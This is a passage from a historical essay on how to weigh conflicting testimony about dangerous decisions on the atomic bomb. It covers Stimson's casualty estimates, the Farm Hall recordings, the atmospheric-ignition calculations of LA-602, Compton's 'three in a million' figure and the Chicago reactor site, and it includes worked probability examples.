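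The military historian D. M. Giangreco replied with documents. In American Heritage's *Did Truman Need to Drop the Bomb?*, he describes a memorandum that former president Herbert Hoover wrote for Truman in May 1945, warning that an invasion could kill 500,000 to 1,000,000 Americans. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* reports that Bernstein had maintained there was no proof Truman ever saw it. Giangreco found papers showing that Truman sent it to a senior official on 4 June and then asked Stimson and two others for written comments. The army had also been planning for heavy losses. Another American Heritage article describes a March 1945 forecast that the Pacific war would need 720,000 replacements for dead and evacuated soldiers, at 40,000 a month.

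Stimson passed Hoover's memorandum to the army staff, who told him that the figure was "entirely too high under the present plan of campaign". An article on History News Network emphasises the condition, which the staff had underlined, and adds that a million dead was double the army's own estimates. If so, the army was estimating around half a million dead, more than ten times the Joint War Plans Committee's figure from that June, and the two estimates can hardly describe the same campaign.

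Truman's later figures varied too. Mises Wire quotes a letter to the air force's historians in which Truman recalled Marshall predicting at least a quarter of a million American casualties, and perhaps a million. In his 1955 memoirs he wrote of half a million lives.

| Source | What it covers | Deaths | All casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover, May 1945 | Invasion of Japan | 500,000 to 1,000,000 | None given |
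| Joint War Plans Committee, 15 June 1945 | Kyushu and the Tokyo plain | 46,000 | 220,000 |
| Chiefs' comparison, 18 June 1945 | First 30 days on Kyushu | None given | Up to about 31,000 |
| Stimson, 1947 | Whole campaign, to late 1946 or beyond | None given | Over 1,000,000 |
| Truman's letter to the air force historians | Tokyo plain and other landings | None given | 250,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Truman's memoirs, 1955 | Invasion of Japan | 500,000 | None given |

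People on both sides have mixed up these figures. Mitchell says Stimson claimed a million lives saved, and Sherwin, another critic, says he published a figure of half a million killed. In the planners' estimates, about one in five casualties was a death, so Stimson's million casualties would mean roughly 210,000 dead. Ham mistakenly treats the 31,000 as an estimate for the whole invasion, when it covered one month on one island.

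Giangreco's documents disprove the strongest version of the charge, that nobody in government had seen such numbers before Hiroshima, but they don't show that the military planners believed those numbers. Stimson could truthfully write that he "was informed" to expect terrible casualties, because he had read Hoover's memorandum, but he didn't mention that his own staff had told him Hoover's figure was too high.

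A reader checking Stimson's account needs to know what information he and Truman had when they decided, even if it was wrong. The planners may well have been wrong about how many casualties an invasion would have caused, since wartime estimates usually assumed too few Japanese defenders, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *The Invasion That Didn't Happen*.

### What else Stimson added and left out

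In his diary for May and June 1945, Stimson wrote several passages about how the bomb might help the United States deal with the Soviet Union. Sherwin points out that none of this is in the article. Stimson also left out the Soviet attack on Japanese forces in August, although he credited the surrender mainly to the bomb. He did report that Japan had made "tentative proposals" to Moscow for a negotiated peace, but not that the Americans knew this from intercepted messages. Outsiders could not check much of this at first, because his diaries were closed to researchers until 1959 and many of the intercepts stayed secret until 1995.

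Some critics exaggerate what Stimson left out. Mitchell writes that Conant insisted on removing any mention of the discussions about letting Japan keep its emperor. But the published article includes the July memorandum, in which Stimson advised Truman that allowing a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty would make surrender more likely. Stimson also told readers that the Allies' final warning to Japan did not mention the emperor. Anyone checking a claim that something was cut should read the published text as well.

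*Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009) gives a clear example of Stimson adding a reason later. On 29 May 1945, officials met to discuss softening the surrender terms, and Stimson argued for waiting. After the war he explained that a concession might have looked like weakness while the fighting on Okinawa was going badly, but the accounts written at the time don't mention Okinawa. In his diary Stimson called the meeting "awkward" because some of those present did not know about the atomic bomb and he could not discuss it in front of them. The later reason is plausible and reflects better on him, but the diary entry is better evidence of what he was thinking.

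Malloy also disputes how Stimson's defenders frame the decision. He finds that senior officials argued about where, when and how to use the bomb, but finds no evidence that they ever debated whether to use it at all or treated it as the alternative to an invasion. Other writers then built on Stimson's version. In a history published by the U.S. Army (1957), Louis Morton called Stimson's article the first authoritative explanation of the decision. He wrote that no responsible official had ever questioned using the bomb, and quoted Stimson as evidence. Morton's history therefore does not independently confirm Stimson's claim.

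The article discusses at least two risks, which belong in different places on the scale. On 18 June, Truman and his chiefs discussed possible American losses on Kyushu, and he told them to go ahead, so that risk was raised and accepted. The exaggerated casualty figure makes the danger look larger but doesn't change its category. Truman had not yet authorised the later landing near Tokyo, so there was no decision about that landing to classify.

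The other risk was that the bomb would kill a great many civilians when a warning or a demonstration might have been enough. On 11 June, scientists in Chicago urged Stimson's office to hold a demonstration, partly because they feared an arms race. Five days later, a panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer, reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. On 27 June, Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, recommended giving Japan two or three days' warning. According to these records, the leaders examined the risk and accepted it. But Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation". He was admitting something against his own interest, which is a good reason to treat the risk as closer to "set aside" than to examined and accepted.

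### The German physicists at Farm Hall

For six months from July 1945, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded them. Most had worked on the German uranium project. Werner Heisenberg was its most influential scientist, and Walther Gerlach had been its chief administrator in the last years of the war. The group learned about Hiroshima just before dinner on 6 August.

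After the war, some of the German physicists let it be known that they had kept the bomb from Hitler on principle. The journalist Robert Jungk gave this story its widest audience in a 1956 book based partly on interviews with Heisenberg and his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* contains a much earlier version. On the first evening, Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, the chemist who had helped to discover nuclear fission, replied, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed." That night Erich Bagge, who had worked on separating uranium isotopes, told a colleague that the idea was absurd. It might be true of Weizsäcker, he said, "but not for all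 of us".

Weizsäcker gave other reasons the same evening, including that they had all been convinced they could not finish the job during the war. Heisenberg said they would not have had "the moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers. He also said that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be building an engine, their word for a reactor, rather than a bomb. The next day Weizsäcker gave a more flattering version, saying history would record that the Germans had developed a peaceful engine under Hitler, while the Americans and the English had made "this ghastly weapon of war". On 8 August the group agreed on a written statement that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the means available in Germany.

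Max von Laue, the only one of the ten who had never worked on the project, later called this account the *Lesart*, or version. In a 1959 letter, Laue recalled that Weizsäcker had led the discussions at table and that he himself had not heard anyone mention an ethical point of view. The letter is often used against the others, but Laue was also writing in retrospect, fourteen years later. Weizsäcker had used the words "on principle" on the first evening. Laue may have been thinking of later conversations, or he may have forgotten.

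In *Bomb Apologetics*, Jeremy Bernstein and David Cassidy compared the physicists' remarks with wartime documents. They point out that in 1940 Weizsäcker himself suggested to the German army's weapons bureau that a new element, made in a reactor, could serve as a nuclear explosive. That is hard to reconcile with a refusal on principle, at least at the start. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that the state had trusted the physicists too little to support a bomb, but by 1942 it trusted him enough to let him travel to neutral Switzerland.

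Readers can also use the recordings to check whether the Germans had a bomb to withhold. Late on 6 August, Heisenberg explained to Hahn how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Each fission releases about two neutrons, which split two more nuclei, so after 80 doublings some 10²⁴ nuclei have split, roughly the number in a kilogram. He assumed a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between fissions. The average distance a randomly moving particle gets from its starting point is about the length of one step times the square root of the number of steps, so 80 steps would carry a neutron about 54 centimetres. He concluded that the bomb needed a ball of uranium-235 with that radius, weighing about a ton.

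Bernstein and Cassidy calculate that such a ball would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. The method was also wrong. A chain reaction grows if enough neutrons cause another fission before they escape, and that happens in a much smaller lump. Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had "never worked it out", because he had never believed anyone could get pure uranium-235. He gave his colleagues a much better calculation on 14 August, after a week's thought.

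It would have been easier for Heisenberg to let Hahn think he knew the answer, which makes his admission that he had never done the calculation more credible. The admission undermines the claim that the Germans knew how to build a bomb and chose not to. It doesn't show why he hadn't done the calculation, since he might have found the idea repugnant or thought it impracticable. Bernstein and Cassidy conclude that the physicists had convinced themselves that a wartime bomb was not feasible, partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated some of the difficulties.

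### Bagge's diary and Bohr's letters

Even a document written at the time may have been altered before publication. In 1957 Bagge and a colleague published extracts from the diary he had kept at Farm Hall, edited to suggest that the Germans had never thought seriously about a bomb. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022), in the original he laments that some of Germany's "best physicists" had not lifted a finger to help separate uranium-235. Readers who took the printed diary as a record from 1945 were therefore reading an account that had been reshaped in retrospect.

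Unsent letters by the Danish physicist Niels Bohr provide a different sort of check on Heisenberg's account. Heisenberg visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, and they talked privately about the military use of nuclear energy. Jungk's book included part of a letter in which Heisenberg gave his side of the conversation. Bohr read the book in Danish in 1957 and drafted several replies but sent none. In one he recalled coming away with the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. His family released the drafts in 2002.

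Bohr never sent the letters he drafted, so he probably wasn't writing to win over the public. But he was remembering a conversation with Heisenberg from sixteen years earlier, after a book had made him angry about it. Weizsäcker responded that Bohr's memory was "deeply mistaken". The drafts show that Bohr strongly rejected Heisenberg's account, but they can't settle what Heisenberg said, because nobody wrote down the words at the time.

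### What people have made of the transcripts

The British and American governments released the transcripts in 1992, and many people expected them to end the argument. Thomas Powers published a book the next year presenting Heisenberg as a resister who denied Hitler the bomb. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose used the same transcripts to argue that Heisenberg was morally equivalent to the worst of the Nazis. Weizsäcker said they confirmed everything he and his colleagues had said in public. But Jungk admitted late in life that wishful thinking had shaped his book.

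Readers with different views can find support in the Farm Hall transcripts partly because the transcripts are incomplete. The British transcribed only what seemed useful to intelligence, then reused the disks. Apart from a few passages, only the English translation survives, so nobody can check the tone of voice or, in most places, the German wording. The ten men, shocked and frightened, also contradicted one another and themselves. Mark Walker's explanation, published before the transcripts were released, fits the wartime documents best. He argued that officials and scientists thought a bomb would come too late for a war they expected to win quickly, and that there was no conspiracy to keep it from Hitler.

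Groves had the reports before any of them, because he received the first copy of each in 1945. In his 1962 memoir he quoted Heisenberg calling the bomb "the quickest way of ending the war", as if a former enemy had endorsed the American decision. In the transcript, Weizsäcker calls the bombing madness, and Heisenberg replies that one could "equally well say" it was the quickest way to end the war. A moment later he says he still doesn't believe a word about the bomb. He was making a debating point about a weapon he thought was a bluff. Few readers in 1962 could have checked the quotation, because the transcripts were still secret.

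The risk that German physicists would give Hitler a bomb is harder to classify than anything in Stimson's article. Bagge recalled that at a meeting in Berlin on 8 September 1939, someone said it was an open question whether one ought to do such a thing. He said the physicist Walther Bothe then stood up and answered, "Gentlemen, it must be done." Weizsäcker objected that half the people there had been against it. If Bagge was right, somebody raised the moral danger and the meeting set it aside almost at once. But he was recalling the scene six years later, during a quarrel, so any classification is provisional.

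### How much a statement should count

A short calculation with invented figures shows why an admission usually deserves more weight than a reassurance. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a programme's leaders checked a particular danger, and starts out thinking it equally likely that they did or didn't. One of the leaders writes in his memoir, "We checked and it was safe." If that is true, the chance that he would say so might be 0.9. If it is false, the chance might still be 0.6, because he could misremember or want to look careful.

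The reader updates the odds by multiplying them by the ratio of these two chances. This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. Here the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2, and the probability that the leaders checked rises from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent.

Suppose he admits instead that nobody checked. The chance of his saying this might be 0.3 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. The admission would then be six times as likely if true, which raises the probability that nobody checked from 50 to about 86 per cent. Leaders seldom make such admissions even when they are true, but they make them far less often when they are false.

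The answer depends on the speaker's motives. If taking the blame would make him look honest and in command, the chance of his making a false admission might be 0.15 rather than 0.05. The ratio would then fall to 2 and the probability to 67 per cent. To assess Heisenberg's remark to Hahn, a reader would have to estimate how likely Heisenberg was to falsely claim ignorance to a close colleague in a conversation he thought was private.

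A leader who tells the same reassuring story in five interviews has given one piece of evidence, because each telling comes from the same memory. A reader who multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each interview would reach 88 per cent, slightly more than the figure for the admission. Stimson's article and the histories that quote it also count as one piece of evidence.

A memoir's silence can also be evidence. On the original figures, a leader who had checked has a 0.1 chance of not mentioning it, and one who hadn't has a 0.4 chance. If the memoir is silent, the probability that he checked drops from 50 to 20 per cent. But if a security reviewer removes half of all such statements, whether true or false, the chances of silence rise to 0.55 and 0.7, and the probability that he checked drops only to 44 per cent.

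### Where the records run out

Secrecy affects records made at the time as much as it affects memoirs. Stimson did not mention the atomic bomb in his July 1945 memorandum, although he later wrote that it was "well forward in our minds". Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, noted only that the meeting of 29 May had put off the surrender terms for undisclosed "military reasons". Without Stimson's diary, a historian could easily conclude that the bomb had nothing to do with the delay. If the minutes do not mention a danger, the leaders may have ignored it or discussed it elsewhere in a smaller group.

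Records made at the time are free of hindsight, but people also write them for effect. The chiefs who compared Kyushu with Luzon were asking Truman to approve the landing, and a low casualty estimate helped their case. An engineer who expects an accident may write a memo mainly to protect himself, and his manager may keep the minutes vague for the same reason. At Farm Hall, Gerlach warned a colleague that there were things one could not discuss "in the presence of Englishmen". He did not know the English were listening, which makes the remark more believable, but the remark also shows that these men would tailor a story to an audience they knew about.

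The well-documented cases are also a skewed sample. Historians have plenty of material on the atomic bomb because it worked, and on the shuttle accidents because people died. Projects that were cancelled early, or that ran for years with a serious flaw and never failed, leave fewer memoirs and hardly any inquiries.

This can badly distort an estimate of how often leaders neglect risks. In another invented example, 100 of 200 dangerous programmes have leaders who neglected a serious risk. Disaster strikes 10 per cent of these careless programmes and 2 per cent of the careful ones, which makes twelve disasters, ten of them in careless programmes. Someone who reads only the inquiries will find neglect in 83 per cent of cases, when the true share is 50, and will never hear about the 90 programmes whose leaders neglected a risk but had no disaster. Someone who reads only the memoirs of successful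 leaders will underestimate neglect, because those 90 programmes look much like the 98 careful ones that also ended well.

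## Comparing witnesses who disagree about igniting the atmosphere

Leaders who remember the same danger differently may all be honest, because each may have seen a different part of the decision. A reader can ask what each witness could have known and whether one was repeating another's account. Anything they still agree on after those checks is fairly reliable, especially if one of them would have preferred to deny it. The fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere is a good case to practise on, because the physicists wrote out their argument and anyone can check it.

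### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb test, Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, which would be fuelled by deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In a 1991 interview, Bethe recalled that Teller came in one day and asked what the heat of an atomic bomb would do to the air. The science journalist John Horgan (2015) published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

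Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction might spread around the world. The hydrogen in seawater raised the same worry about the oceans.

Bethe said the idea caused "great excitement". Oppenheimer took it to Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the project's Chicago laboratory and was then Oppenheimer's superior. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". According to Bethe, Teller soon accepted this, and so did Oppenheimer when he came back. Teller later asked Emil Konopinski, a physicist at Los Alamos, to study the problem more fully.

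### The argument of LA-602

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report of August 1946, usually called LA-602. A fire spreads only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. They compared the two rates for air over a wide range of temperatures and exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure of the data.

Nitrogen nuclei all carry a positive charge and repel one another, so they must collide very fast to fuse. Nobody had measured how often such collisions led to fusion. The three physicists assumed that fast nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, which gave each nucleus a target area, or cross-section, of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). They also assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most they expected from any reaction that would happen often. The energy gained each second, per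 nitrogen nucleus, is then

gain = ½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, σ is the cross-section, and v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. Physicists also give very high temperatures in MeV, and at 10 MeV the formula yields about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

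The losses come from electrons, which break loose from their atoms in air this hot. An electron gives off radiation whenever it swerves past a nucleus, and the energy escapes because air is very transparent to this radiation. Konopinski and his colleagues called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. At lower temperatures it is very large, because few nuclei collide hard enough to fuse. It shrinks as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. They described this as the only disquieting feature of their results.

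A safety factor of 1.6 means that, even on the most dangerous assumptions, air at the worst temperature would lose 1.6 units of energy for every unit it gained, so the reaction would die out. It does not give the odds of ignition. If the true cross-section were half the assumed one, the factor would double to 3.2, and later measurements suggest that it is indeed under 1 barn. A temperature of 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

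The bomb would also have to heat a large amount of air to that temperature. Nitrogen fusion produces fast helium nuclei, which travel about 57 metres before giving up most of their energy. If the fireball were smaller than that, they would escape and carry away the heat needed to keep the reaction going. The fireball would therefore need a radius of at least 57 metres, and would contain nearly a thousand tonnes of air. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. The three physicists thought that at most 1 per cent of it would. By that estimate, the first atomic bomb was too small by a factor of roughly a hundred million.

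In the larger fireball of a much bigger bomb, escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off still more of their energy, making ignition even harder. This is a form of the Compton effect, named after Arthur Compton, to whom Oppenheimer had taken the problem.

Konopinski and his colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread. But they allowed that air might burn in some more complicated way they had not considered. They also warned that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work on it "highly desirable".

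LA-602 was finished thirteen months after the first atomic test, Trinity, so it can't show by itself what anyone knew before the test. Some retellings obscure this timing. *forestalling atmospheric ignition* includes one in which Teller and Konopinski announce their findings six months before Trinity. They apparently did write a report in 1943, which would be much better evidence, but it remains unpublished.

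### The witnesses side by side

Conant, who helped oversee the project from Washington, lay on a tarpaulin ten miles from the bomb to watch the Trinity test. The notes he wrote the next day, Conant (1945), *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*, are the closest thing to a record of the fear made at the time. He described a white light that filled the sky and lasted much longer than he expected. He immediately thought that the atmosphere had ignited, a possibility "jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier". Bethe recalled one such joke, in which the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on ignition to relieve the tension.

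That October, Teller wrote to Fermi about whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the air. Later in 1945 Bethe gave the Senate's atomic energy committee what Time called "a relieving note of cheer". Compton told his story in a 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, and again in 1959 to the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote it up for a Sunday newspaper supplement. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* covers both of Compton's versions and quotes more of Bethe's later remarks.

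| Date | Witness and setting | What he said about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| July 1945 | Conant, private notes | Thought for a moment that it had happened |
| October 1945 | Teller, letter to Fermi | "Not the remotest possibility" with a hydrogen bomb, but the risk had been greater at Trinity |
| 1945 | Bethe, Senate committee | "Extremely unlikely" |
| August 1946 | Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, LA-602 | Unreasonable to expect, but more work desirable |
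| 1956 | Compton, memoir | It would have been "the ultimate catastrophe" |
| 1959 | Compton, as told by Buck | A tiny but definite chance |
| 1976 | Bethe, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | "No chance whatever" |
| 1982 | Bethe, interview | "I didn't believe it from the first minute" |
| 1991 | Bethe, interview with Horgan | "Absolute nonsense" |

Bethe's language became firmer over the years. Hindsight bias could explain this, since the world had by then survived hundreds of nuclear explosions, but there are other explanations. In 1945 he told the senators it was unlikely "that there will be any possibility" of igniting the air or sea, so he was also speaking about bombs that nobody had yet designed. And scientists who think something is impossible often say "extremely unlikely" out of habit. Even in 1991 he said "incredibly unlikely" when describing his own 1942 result, moments after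 calling the whole idea nonsense.

Bethe also had a reason to be impatient with the subject. In 1975 a radiation physicist, H. C. Dudley, revived Buck's story in an alarming article for the *Bulletin*, and Bethe wrote a rebuttal. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein, who suspects that Bethe was "pretty sick of this issue" by 1991 and played down the effort and the lingering concern of 1945.

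Teller's letter gives some support to this. He wrote that the conclusions before Trinity had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". This was an uncomfortable admission for someone in his position, but he was arguing that the hydrogen bomb was safe, and describing the earlier conclusions as less certain made the new weapon look better by comparison. The remark would be stronger evidence if he had written it before the test.

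Conant's fright and Bethe's calm are easy to reconcile. Bethe had done the calculation, and he told Horgan that his only worry at Trinity was that the initiator, which he had helped design, might fail and make the bomb fizzle. Conant was a chemist who knew of the danger from other people's discussions, and he saw a flash much bigger than he expected. His notes are good evidence that people still had the idea in mind that morning, but not that anyone who understood the physics took it seriously.

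Bethe and Compton also knew about different things. Bethe knew what the calculation showed, but he was not there when Oppenheimer and Compton talked by a lake in Michigan. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations, though he did know what he had asked for. Bethe is therefore the better source on whether the air could burn, while Compton's account deserves more weight on how alarmed he and Oppenheimer were. Bethe partly supports Compton about the alarm, because he remembered Oppenheimer calling it "a terrible possibility", although he told the 1982 interviewer that in Oppenheimer's place he wouldn't have bothered to make the trip.

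### Checking the dates

Nautilus dates the meeting by the lake to July 1943 and has Oppenheimer travelling from Los Alamos. Bethe and *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) both place Teller's question at Berkeley in 1942, before Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos. The Nautilus article also says the bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki "three years later", which fits 1942 and not 1943. The earlier date is almost certainly right, and it matters because in 1942 Oppenheimer was asking whether to begin designing a bomb at all, with years left to check the answer.

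Bethe made a larger mistake when he told Horgan that Compton had given his interview in 1947 or 1948, more than a decade too early. The mistake weakens his explanation of Compton, whom he pictured as still haunted by the idea soon after the war. Compton spoke to Buck fourteen years after Trinity and three years after publishing his own version. Bethe's account of the physics isn't weakened, because he could work it out again.

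Compton's account is also odd because, as Nautilus points out, he seems to describe Oppenheimer's news as the discovery of fusion itself. Physicists had known about fusion for decades, and Bethe had explained in 1939 how it powers the Sun. Compton presumably meant the discovery that a fission bomb might set fusion off. A reader who took him literally would think the physicists had just discovered a previously unknown process, and would judge their confidence a few weeks later much more harshly.

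### Three in a million

The most famous detail of the story is a number, and writers disagree about it. According to Nautilus, Buck reported that Compton would let the project go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. According to Horgan, Compton approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million. The first figure is nine times the second. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-three-million chance to fewer than 800.

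The writers also differ on whether the number was a limit Compton set beforehand or the result of a calculation. The two accounts are probably compatible. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the end of Buck's passage, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", after which the project continued. A result can only be "slightly less" than a figure already given, so Buck seems to have reported a limit and then a result just below it. Later writers kept only one of the two. Three in a million fits this reading best, and "one in three million" is an easy mistake to make when repeating the number from memory or from another article.

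It is much less clear that Compton ever used such a number during the war. Buck printed it seventeen years after the meeting by the lake, and the writers who repeat it don't cite a wartime document. Her interview also isn't fully independent of the memoir. In a memoir passage quoted by Ord, Compton wrote that even Nazi rule would be preferable to risking "the final curtain on mankind", and Buck quotes him saying almost exactly the same words. Nautilus questions how much of the interview really took place.

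But the memoir passage contains no number, so Buck must have got it somewhere else. Compton may have said it to her. He liked to put figures on his confidence. Late in 1942 he wrote that plutonium production had a 99 per cent chance of success and a working bomb 90 per cent, according to extracts from Groves's memoir in Isegoria's *He was invited by Compton on the ground that he was the* (2025). Groves called this by far the most optimistic estimate he received before Trinity, and not at all justified by what people knew. "Three in a million" may likewise have been a way of saying that Compton had felt very sure.

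Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe was not at the interview, and Compton had died in 1962, so nobody could ask him. But Bethe's objection to the number is strong. The calculation in LA-602 produces a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, and if the ratio is always above one, the air doesn't burn. To turn that into three chances in a million, somebody would have had to estimate how likely the physicists were to be wrong about the nuclear data or to have missed a reaction, and there is no sign that anyone did. A result just under the limit would also be suspicious.

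The number Buck published in 1959 was most likely three in a million. It may come from something Compton told her about how safe he had wanted the bomb to be. Nobody should quote it as the wartime physicists' estimate, though people still do, lately in arguments about AI.

### A secret check by interested parties

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, credits the scientists with taking Teller's question seriously and assigning very good people to it. But he criticises the secrecy, which kept the calculations from getting even the outside review that a typical academic paper gets. He adds that the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb, which made them vulnerable to wishful thinking. He also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its physicists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was thorough enough.

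He thinks that, even with the secrecy, they could have asked a "red team" to make the best possible case against going ahead, and a separate group of physicists to study the problem from scratch. He argues that the chance of a major error should have been below 1 per cent. His example of such an error is a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that exploded with three times the predicted force.

A short calculation shows why he worries about errors when the answer was "impossible". If the argument is sound, the chance of disaster is zero. If it is flawed, the chance is unknown. The overall chance is therefore

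P(disaster) = P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that such a flaw would lead to disaster. The overall risk is then one in 100,000, more than three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. These figures are invented, but with a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, meeting that limit would also require showing that most flaws would be harmless.

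In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the law professor Eric Johnson makes a broader version of the complaint, arguing that government agencies judge the dangers of their own experiments badly because they want the experiments to happen. American regulators often step in when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Compton's supposed limit was three times as high, and it applied to the whole human race. But Johnson also writes that the Manhattan Project scientists "wagered" that the world would survive and "threw the switch", citing a 1976 article that Bethe wrote to deny that there had been any wager.

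Bethe's defenders can reply that the physics was sound. Bethe told Horgan that it later turned out to be very difficult to ignite even liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb, and deuterium is a far better fuel than air. Wellerstein describes two later checks. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to redo the calculation from first principles, and they found better methods but reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, after Dudley's article, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ran it again on modern computers. They found that even the oceans could burn only if they held twenty times as much deuterium as they do and were ignited by a bomb far beyond anything anyone could build.

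The comparison with the 1954 test also needs some care, because that prediction was a best estimate, whereas LA-602 deliberately used assumptions that made fusion easier. A threefold error in the rate of nitrogen fusion would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, but the bomb would still have had about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed to heat the air.

This answers whether the air could have burned, but it doesn't address Ord's complaint about who checked. Breit's review came six years after Trinity. Judging the wartime checking by its result would also be outcome bias, because a careless group could have reached the same correct answer.

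At least one physicist held Ord's standard at the time. Early in 1946, before the navy exploded a bomb underwater, the Nobel-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about the danger of igniting the sea. In the letter, which reached Groves, Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he found the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" very weak. He mainly worried that the public would turn against science if it later learned that the case for safety had been flimsy.

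Bethe and Compton both describe leaders raising the danger of atmospheric ignition, examining it and going ahead, so it belongs under "raised and accepted". It doesn't count as "acted on" because nobody changed the bomb or the test to make ignition less likely. If Bethe was right about his 1942 result, the only risk left to accept was that he had made a mistake. Conant knew about the danger, but none of these accounts mentions anyone raising it with Stimson, or with Roosevelt or Truman, the elected leaders responsible for the project.

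Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that German leaders also discussed whether a bomb might destroy the world. In a memoir that Nautilus dates to 1970, he wrote that he had asked Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth becoming a glowing star, and sometimes joked about it. If Speer remembered correctly, the Germans raised the risk and set it aside. The story is believable, since Heisenberg admitted at Farm Hall that he had never worked out how a bomb would behave, but Speer is the only source for it. Nautilus adds that Germany failed to pursue a bomb with conviction because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time, not because of this fear.

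### The reactor under the football stands

Compton also wrote about a danger he had kept from his superior. In the autumn of 1942 Fermi was preparing to build the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium among them. Compton had chosen a site in the Argonne forest outside Chicago, but a strike delayed the buildings there until the end of the year. Fermi suggested using a squash court under the stands of the university's disused football field, in a crowded part of the city, and Compton told him to go ahead.

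UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* (2017) quotes Compton's memoir on why he didn't ask the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins, for permission. Compton wrote that he should have asked by every rule of protocol, but that Hutchins was a lawyer and "in no position to make an independent judgment of the hazards involved". Hutchins could only have said no out of concern for the university's welfare, Compton wrote, "And this answer would have been wrong." Compton therefore took the responsibility himself.

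Compton admits that he knowingly broke the rules. Because this admission counts against him, he very likely didn't tell Hutchins. The rest of his account is self-justification. He presents his silence as a kindness to Hutchins, whom it would have been "unfair" to ask. He says that a refusal would have been wrong, but he could say so only because the reactor had worked. Taking the responsibility also makes him look decisive.

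Compton's better argument rests on what he knew beforehand. Fermi had calculated that the reactor would take some minutes to double its power, and Compton says he checked the figures carefully. A small share of the neutrons in a reactor emerge seconds after the fissions that cause them, and as long as the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons, it grows slowly. Operators would have plenty of time to stop it by pushing in the control rods, which absorb neutrons. Compton wrote that this would hold if the calculation "proved correct", so he understood that he was relying on a prediction.

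That is a reasonable case for the reactor's safety, but it doesn't explain why Compton couldn't make it to Hutchins. If a person who can't check the physics has no right to refuse, then nobody outside the project could have refused anything. Compton had also set himself a deadline by predicting a chain reaction by 1 January 1943, and waiting for Argonne would have put that at risk. He and his colleagues believed they were racing the Germans, so a few weeks seemed important. But on 1 December, the day before the reactor first ran, Groves told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works.

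Groves's memoir gives a different impression of who knew. In the passage Isegoria reproduces, Compton asks, "Why wait for Argonne?" Groves had "serious misgivings", because nobody knew how far the danger would reach if the reactor exploded. He discussed them with Compton but didn't interfere. He stayed away from the first run to avoid showing his concern.

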